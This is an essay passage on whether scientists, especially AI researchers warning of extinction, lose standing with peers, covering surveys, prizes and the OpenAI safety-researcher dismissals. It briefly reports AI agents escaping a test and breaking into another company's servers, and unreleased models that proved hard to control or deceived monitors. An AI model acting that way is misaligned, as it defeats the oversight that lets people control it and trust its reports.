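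In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists. Some worried that advocates might compromise their impartiality, invite accusations of biased science or abuse their authority. Others saw warning the public as a duty and a way to defend the credibility of science. The interviews recorded scientists' own objections, so they provide more direct evidence of disapproval than most of the surveys on popularization.

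It still isn't evidence that scientists think less of an advocate's research. In April 2022, scientists from a British group allied with Extinction Rebellion glued themselves to the windows of a government department, and police arrested eight people. A hydrologist might think a colleague was foolish to join such a protest and still think highly of her research.

For *Scientists as activists*, Finnerty (2026) spent two years with that group as both a member and an observer. The scientists became more willing to take risks as they gained experience, but concerns about their profession still affected what they would do. Encouragement from peers helped keep them involved. Finnerty studied people who had already decided to become activists, so the findings don't show how many others stayed away because they feared for their careers.

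Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists from various countries, who generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions online about subjects in their own field but inappropriate to do so about other subjects. They believed that other scientists felt the same way, so there was little sign of pluralistic ignorance on this question.

The 128 scientists did overestimate the *public's* reaction. The researchers told them that people gave scientists who kept their politics off social media an average of 7.2 out of 10 for trust, and offered a bonus for correctly guessing the rating of scientists who posted about politics. They predicted a loss of 30 percent, but the measured loss was 16.6 percent. Even that is probably too high for a typical academic, because it is close to the simple average of the four penalties in the table, which gives the strong Republican as much weight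 as each of the others. The academics on Twitter were mostly moderate liberals, for whom the loss would be nearer 7 to 11 percent.

None of this measures what happens to advocates' careers. Researchers could test this by extending the experiment with the invented chemist's CV. One version could list a television series she presented explaining how pesticides work, and another could list a series she presented calling for a ban on some of them. If chemists rated her research lower in the second version, it would be good evidence that advocacy harms a scientist's standing among peers more than explanation does.

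### Whether colleagues would react as the public does

The experiments on the public are a poor guide to the size of any penalty among peers. Participants knew almost nothing about Dr Wilson beyond a short biography and one post, so the post was bound to affect their opinion. Any penalty among colleagues may be smaller, because they can read an advocate's papers, and those should matter more to them than her tweets.

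Peers may also be stricter than the public about impartiality. Van Sebille and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people in the United States and Germany thought a scientist who advocated climate policies was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. The public might not mind this much, since about 70 percent in each country wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. But it might matter a great deal to a scientist reviewing a grant application, because an applicant who isn't objective may design a study to get the answer she wants.

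Unlike the public, colleagues also have a practical reason to object. If an activist lowers public trust in her whole field, as in the second experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, other researchers may be harmed by a protest they had no part in. They could resent her for it even if they agreed with her politics and admired her research.

Partisanship probably affects how scientists judge their colleagues to some extent, since scientists have political loyalties too. If so, the penalty for advocacy would depend on the politics of the department. Suppose 80 percent of its members reacted to a colleague's tweets as the Democratic participants did, and 20 percent as the Republican ones did. A strongly Democratic scientist would lose about 5 percent of her credibility, and a strongly Republican one about 50 percent. Both figures are probably too high for real colleagues, but the Republican might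 still lose more. Some advocates would then lose standing for the side they take rather than for advocating at all.

Surveys give some reason to expect that scientists react mildly when colleagues give ordinary policy advice. Thürmer and colleagues cite American and German research in which scientists supported political and public engagement by scientists more than the public did. Since the public barely penalized most policy recommendations, a severe penalty from colleagues would be surprising. But scientists might apply different standards on a hiring committee than in a survey.

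### A dismissal after a protest

An employer can punish a scientist for advocacy regardless of what her colleagues think of her. In December 2022 Rose Abramoff, an earth scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA, interrupted a session at the American Geophysical Union's autumn meeting. They unfurled a banner urging scientists to get out of the lab and into the streets. Oak Ridge fired Abramoff soon afterwards. In a January 2023 *New York Times* essay, she wrote that the laboratory had accused her of misusing government resources by engaging in a personal activity on a work trip, and of breaking its code of business ethics and conduct.

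These reasons are about her conduct, and they would apply equally to any employee who interrupted the meeting, whatever the complaint or the quality of the employee's research. So her dismissal doesn't show that she lost any standing among her peers.

The stated reason may not have been the only one. An employer that depends on public money might want to avoid political trouble and use a breach of the travel rules as an excuse. Testing this would require knowing how Oak Ridge had treated other employees who did something personal on a work trip. Kalmus kept his job after the same protest, so the outcome seems to have depended partly on the employer.

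The American Geophysical Union's reaction is harder to classify, because the union is a society of scientists. According to Abramoff, it expelled both protesters from the meeting and removed their research from the programme. The union was also responding to the disruption, but withdrawing a talk keeps colleagues from hearing about the research. Losing a job can have a similar effect, because a scientist without a laboratory is likely to publish less. Colleagues may eventually think less of her for that, even if they have never heard of the protest.

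## AI researchers who warn of extinction

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence without worrying about the effect on the company. Hinton had spent decades working on neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Later that month he and Bengio headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes its call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies also signed it.

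Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been giving similar warnings for about ten years. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", Courthouse News reported. According to Fortune (2026), he believed the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm" but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone.

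Bengio has campaigned the hardest. In March 2023 he signed a call to pause training of the largest AI systems, and he later chaired an international report on AI risks for the British government. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build AI that does not act on its own. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely.

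By 2026 many of the people warning about AI worked for the companies building it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond human understanding or control. It asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

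In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted on Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent and called it "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

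Most AI researchers who warn of extinction want governments or companies to act, so they are advocates as well as popularizers. The senior ones have done well since they spoke out, but there is much less evidence about junior researchers.

### How colleagues reacted

Bengio used to be one of the colleagues who didn't take the warnings very seriously. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's 2019 book on the subject before it came out. He understood the argument but thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He was glad that some people were studying AI safety, but he carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT changed his mind, and he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

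Bengio's earlier attitude shows that a researcher can reject a warning without thinking less of the person who gives it. Many colleagues who now disagree with him may regard him the same way.

*‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), an interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covered taboos among AI researchers. Bengio said that the most common reaction to his warnings at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, came from people who studied harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would distract from those injustices. They objected to his choice of subject, and the same objection would apply to a colleague who had never spoken to a journalist.

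Bengio also told University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) that plenty of colleagues had been uneasy about the dangers but had stayed silent "for fear of being judged". He thought this had changed since the open letters of 2023. His account resembles those of the scientists who said that *other* people despised popularizers. He is well placed to hear what colleagues say in private, but he was also campaigning for more of them to speak out, and it helped his case if many already agreed with him.

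Bengio's opponents also claim to speak for silent colleagues. Christopher Manning, who studies AI and language at Stanford, said in 2023 that a large, quiet majority of the field was busy building useful software and did not share the views of the loud people worried about extinction. Neither he nor Bengio offered a count, and both could be right if most researchers were unworried and a sizeable minority were privately afraid.

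LeCun has been the most prominent critic. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told Hinton on social media that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key", according to Business Insider. He thought their warnings would give companies an excuse to protect their business by banning open research and freely available models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, said that big technology companies were exaggerating the risk to get rid of competition from those models.

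These accusations are serious, but they aren't examples of the Sagan effect. LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of helping the wrong side by mistake, and Ng accused companies of acting in bad faith. Neither claimed that Hinton or Bengio had become a worse scientist by talking to the public. If LeCun's opinion of their judgement fell, he had a reason unrelated to fame, since he thought they were wrong about a subject he knew as well as they did.

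Bengio thinks people exaggerate his disagreement with LeCun, and that the two differ on how soon the danger might arrive, according to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*. But timing can hardly explain all of their disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 20 percent, Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 percent, although people who give such estimates don't always mean the same kind of catastrophe.

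The complaint about motives has changed. In 2015 the head of an American think tank called people who worried about AI safety Luddites. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called this a bizarre thing to say about leading AI researchers. By 2023 critics were making the opposite accusation, that warnings from Russell's side served the interests of the biggest technology companies. In September 2026, when company heads themselves began asking for a slowdown, experts interviewed for TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* again questioned whether the calls were valid.

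Company heads who warn about their own products have interests that deserve suspicion. That suspicion applies less to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, and to Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university. But it could apply to LeCun, whose employer was giving away the kind of model he was defending. His argument might still be correct, but people who discount warnings because of the speaker's financial interests should discount reassurances for the same reason.

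Public campaigning also exposed Bengio to judgement for things he didn't say. A BBC headline in May 2023 said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and newsletters such as *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated it. Bengio denies ever saying this. He had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea that their work was useful. A colleague who saw only the headline could easily have thought him melodramatic, much as newspaper readers in 1991 thought Sagan had flatly predicted disaster in Kuwait.

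### How many AI researchers take the risk seriously

A researcher who warns of extinction would probably lose more standing if hardly any colleagues thought it was possible. In the surveys, many researchers think it is possible, but few consider it their main worry.

The most quoted survey is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Some very high answers raised the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a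 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Critics thought the survey exaggerated the concern. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics did the same, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. Critics also pointed to links between Grace's organization, AI Impacts, and effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause human extinction.

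In a larger survey, by contrast, only 3 percent of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were about existential risk. For that survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Most respondents (87 percent) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

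The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as her main worry. She would then match the median in the earlier survey and be among the 97 percent in the later one. Grace's question, on the other hand, can overstate concern about extinction, because Grace asked for a number even from people who had never thought about the subject, and some may have answered "5 percent" as a polite way of saying "probably not".

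O'Donovan and colleagues put 4 percent of answers in a separate category, "alignment and control", which covered worries about keeping AI in line with human values. Some of these respondents may have had extinction in mind, so the share worried mainly about losing control of AI could be as high as 7 percent. The sample also has problems, because the replies analysed came from only about 4 percent of the people invited.

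More of O'Donovan's respondents named hype as their main worry (5.1 percent) than named existential risk. One complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". A colleague's warning of extinction would probably not impress this respondent. But the hype category also covered exaggerated promises, so the 5.1 percent figure doesn't measure how many respondents were annoyed by warnings.

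Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used her 2023 figures to represent human experts.

Concern seems to have grown since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of them may have been worried about jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction. But if these respondents are at all typical, a researcher who publicly asks for a slowdown is no longer taking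 an unusual position.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the researchers who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, and that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main safety arguments. Learning about these arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are more likely to look them up. Critics could add that some researchers study the arguments, find them weak and go back to other work, which would leave the specialists who remain more worried than the arguments deserve.

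None of these surveys measured what researchers thought of colleagues who give warnings. A researcher may admire Hinton or find him irritating, whatever chance they give to extinction. The surveys therefore show how many peers share the fear, but they are only indirect evidence on the belief claim.

AI researchers have misjudged each other's opinions before. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who worked on AI and language, and asked them to guess how their peers would answer some of the questions. The respondents expected nearly half of the field to agree that bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but only about one in six did. The survey also found that 36 percent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This was before ChatGPT, and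 a researcher with this fear might easily have supposed that hardly anyone shared it.

If Bengio is right that fear of being judged kept people quiet, at least part of the reason was probably pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers think. Open letters can reduce it by naming people who share the concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. An engineer who sees that the chief scientist has signed a letter no longer has to guess whether he would disapprove of her signing it.

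### Prizes since the warnings

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, seventeen months after he left Google. He shared it with John Hopfield for work on neural networks, most of it several decades old. By then he was probably the world's best-known AI researcher, and the public knew him mainly for his warnings.

Hinton's warnings did not prevent him from winning a Nobel Prize, the most famous honour in science. But the Nobel rewards discoveries, so the prize doesn't show that the judges approved of his warnings or even gave them much thought. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards the prize, so the people who chose him were mostly not AI researchers. They had less reason than a colleague at Meta to be annoyed about an argument over open-source models.

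LeCun is a useful comparison because he works in the same field as Hinton and Bengio and shared the Turing Award with them, but has spent years telling people not to worry about extinction. In 2025 all three were among the seven people who received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering for their contributions to machine learning. The judges evidently thought all three deserved it, regardless of what they had said about the risk.

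At least one award did recognize safety work. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, gave Russell its award for AI that benefits humanity, citing his research on making AI provably beneficial and his role in creating the field of AI safety. This is better evidence of his peers' respect than a prize for old discoveries. Like the medal that the National Academy of Sciences gave Sagan after refusing to elect him, the award honours service to the public, but Russell's citation also praised his research.

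Prizes are a poor test of whether researchers lose standing by speaking out. Very few people win them, and Hinton and Bengio had finished their most celebrated work long before they began warning about extinction. The committee that gave Hinton the Nobel might still have marked down a less eminent candidate for giving similar interviews.

### Junior researchers

Graduate students and others without permanent jobs have the most to lose. Nobody appears to have compared job offers, grants or promotions among junior AI researchers who speak publicly about extinction with those of similar colleagues who don't. Bengio's remark about fear of being judged suggests that some researchers expected a penalty, but not that anyone received one.

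Two features of the field probably limit the danger. Its main conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer who dislikes a student's opinions usually doesn't know that he is reading her paper. Employers do see her name when she applies for a job, but their views vary widely. A company whose chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* may be glad to have her even if a university department that considers talk of extinction a distraction rejects her. These are inferences from how the field works, and nobody has measured how much either feature helps.

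Friendly employers could also hide a penalty. Suppose ten students who have written articles warning of extinction want to become professors. If universities reject all ten but AI companies hire them at once, a survey of employment would show no damage. But the students would have lost the careers they wanted, and universities would have lost people who might have trained others.

Researchers could look for such effects using the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*. They could match each signatory with a colleague at the same company who had the same rank and length of service but did not sign, and compare their promotions and moves over the next five years. Signing was safer than speaking alone, since more than a thousand people signed, including some of the most senior. So even if the signatories did as well as their colleagues, a student writing a newspaper column alone might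 still lose standing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest case of AI safety researchers losing their jobs came in the autumn of 2026, though they may not have been punished for warning anyone. In early October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people after an internal investigation. Some material had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organization.

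OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October, in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

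The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

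Both sides agree that the dispute concerned communication with outsiders, but they disagree about whether that communication broke the rules. If Korbak gave METR information that OpenAI had told him to withhold, the company could have fired him for that even if it welcomed public warnings. If he told METR only what his job required, and managers disliked the consequences, they would have punished him for helping an independent investigator. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, weeks before the dismissals, and this timing is consistent with either account.

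To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material for ordinary business reasons. If OpenAI had only warned those staff, Balesni's explanation would be much more convincing. A similar comparison would have helped outsiders judge Rose Abramoff's dismissal from Oak Ridge.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, their dismissals were not an example of the Sagan effect. Managers dismissed them, and OpenAI did not criticize their research. The researchers also don't seem to have lost their jobs for being famous or making public predictions. Most people outside the field would have learned their names only because of the dismissals.

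OpenAI once came closer to penalizing people for speaking. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Such a promise goes much further than confidentiality, because it can forbid former employees to repeat criticism that has already been published. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public and said it had never taken anyone's shares, but the threat may still have kept some people quiet.

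### What employees can say

AI companies seem to tolerate general warnings from their staff. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that other leading figures in AI backed Hubinger the day after news organizations reported his estimate. One of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quoted another of Hubinger's September posts and described him as Anthropic's alignment lead, so he had apparently kept a senior job. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

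Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made public safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

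Mills didn't name these people. Hubinger could estimate the chance of human extinction under his own name, but people describing particular models and tests evidently preferred to stay anonymous, most likely because of confidentiality. An estimate of 10 percent reveals nothing about a company's products, while an account of how a model deceived the people monitoring it might reveal a good deal to competitors and investors. So employees are probably freest to give the warnings that are hardest to check, and run the greatest risk when they offer evidence that other scientists could check. This is an inference from a few cases, and companies also have legitimate secrets, including details that could help criminals.

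The companies replied to Mills without attacking the employees. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. People who tell a journalist about their fears are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so Mills's report can't show how common the fears are. But it does suggest that a frightened employee would have many colleagues who felt the same way.

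The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. Any such effect would be hard to detect, because outsiders can't count objections employees decide not to raise. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since Mills found her sources within the next two months.

### Comparison with Sagan

In 1992, scientists from many fields voted in secret on whether to admit Sagan to the National Academy of Sciences, and a third of the votes was enough to keep him out. No single group has that much power over an AI researcher's standing. A company can dismiss her, but a university, a rival company or a charity may then hire her. This probably makes it harder for a hostile minority to do her lasting damage. It also gives more power to employers, who can act without consulting her peers.

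Hinton and Bengio were also safer than Sagan because they had already won their field's highest award when they spoke out. Hinton was 75 when he left Google. Their timing matched the advice Kahneman and Gilbert gave to younger psychologists, although Bengio's account suggests that he hadn't been worried earlier. Sagan was campaigning on nuclear winter almost a decade before the Academy voted on him. His case is more like that of a mid-career researcher who starts warning people now and comes up for a major honour in 2035.

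Hinton and Bengio can obviously claim to be speaking about their own field, because they helped invent the methods they are worried about. But knowing how to build a neural network is different from knowing what governments, companies and machines will do over the next twenty years. Bengio concedes this, writing that AI researchers are used to running experiments but here have to reason more like social scientists, without statistics from earlier encounters with smarter machines. O'Donovan and colleagues object for similar reasons to surveys that treat AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. A colleague could therefore respect Hinton's research and still give his forecast little weight. Sagan's critics could have made the same distinction between his research and his warnings about nuclear winter, which also drew on several fields.

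The commercial stakes are far larger in AI than they were in nuclear winter. Nuclear winter offended people with strong political loyalties, but few astronomers stood to lose money if Sagan was right. Many AI researchers own shares in companies whose value depends on building more powerful systems, and a successful campaign to stop that work would greatly reduce the value of those shares. Bengio focuses instead on how painful he thinks it is for people to accept that their life's work may be harmful, which leads them to look for reassuring arguments. He admits that he is probably biased too. An explanation like this can't settle who is right, because sceptics can reply that predicting the end of the world makes a researcher feel important.

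Many colleagues also share the warners' concern. Only one of Sagan's four co-authors on the nuclear winter paper supported his forecast about Kuwait. By contrast, at least 37.8 percent of Grace's respondents gave a 10 percent chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction, so Hubinger's estimate was not eccentric even by the standards of 2023. Colleagues are unlikely to treat someone as a crank for an opinion that a third of them hold. But a speaker used to audiences worried about AI might overestimate how far colleagues agree. People who came to the Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50 percent beforehand, ten times the researchers' median.

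Finally, events can't easily refute an extinction warning. Sagan's critics had to wait only a few months to see that the smoke from Kuwait had not ruined harvests across Asia. Hubinger's estimate allows almost a 90 percent chance that humanity will survive the next ten years. Suppose that a colleague today thinks a 10 percent risk and a 0.01 percent risk are equally likely to be the right figure. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the colleague should give the higher figure a probability of about 47 percent:

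0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.47

Ten uneventful years should therefore do little harm to Hubinger's reputation. But colleagues may lose patience sooner than the arithmetic justifies, and may remember only that a famous researcher talked about doom and nothing happened. They can also judge warnings by smaller events. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was far from an extinction, but people like Hubinger had been worrying about that sort of failure, and it may have made them look more sensible.

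### Researchers who dismiss the risk

Researchers who are less worried about extinction have also faced public criticism. Bengio wrote in 2023 that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction was incompatible with an open mind, though he said the same about expressing certainty of doom. Opponents can also cite the finding that unworried researchers know less about AI safety to call them ignorant. LeCun probably did not enjoy disagreeing in public with the two people with whom he shared the Turing Award.

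There is no good evidence that dismissing the risk of extinction has harmed anyone's career. LeCun's 2025 prize suggests that it hasn't harmed his, but we can't infer much about junior sceptics from his case, or about junior campaigners from Hinton's. Dismissing the risk has been the easier position in much of the field, since only 9 percent of O'Donovan's respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It may be harder on a safety team at Anthropic, where a new employee who called extinction a fantasy might seem a strange choice for the job. Her colleagues would then be penalizing her for disagreeing with them rather than for speaking publicly.

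AI researchers who warn of extinction could lose standing with their peers for their opinion or for going public with it. An experiment with invented job candidates could separate the two penalties. AI researchers would each rate one candidate, who had written a newspaper article warning of extinction, one calling such warnings hype, or no article. They would then give their own estimate of the risk. If worried researchers marked down the candidate who dismissed the risk, and unworried researchers marked down the one who warned of it, the penalty would be for opinions. If both groups marked down both writers, it would be for going public.
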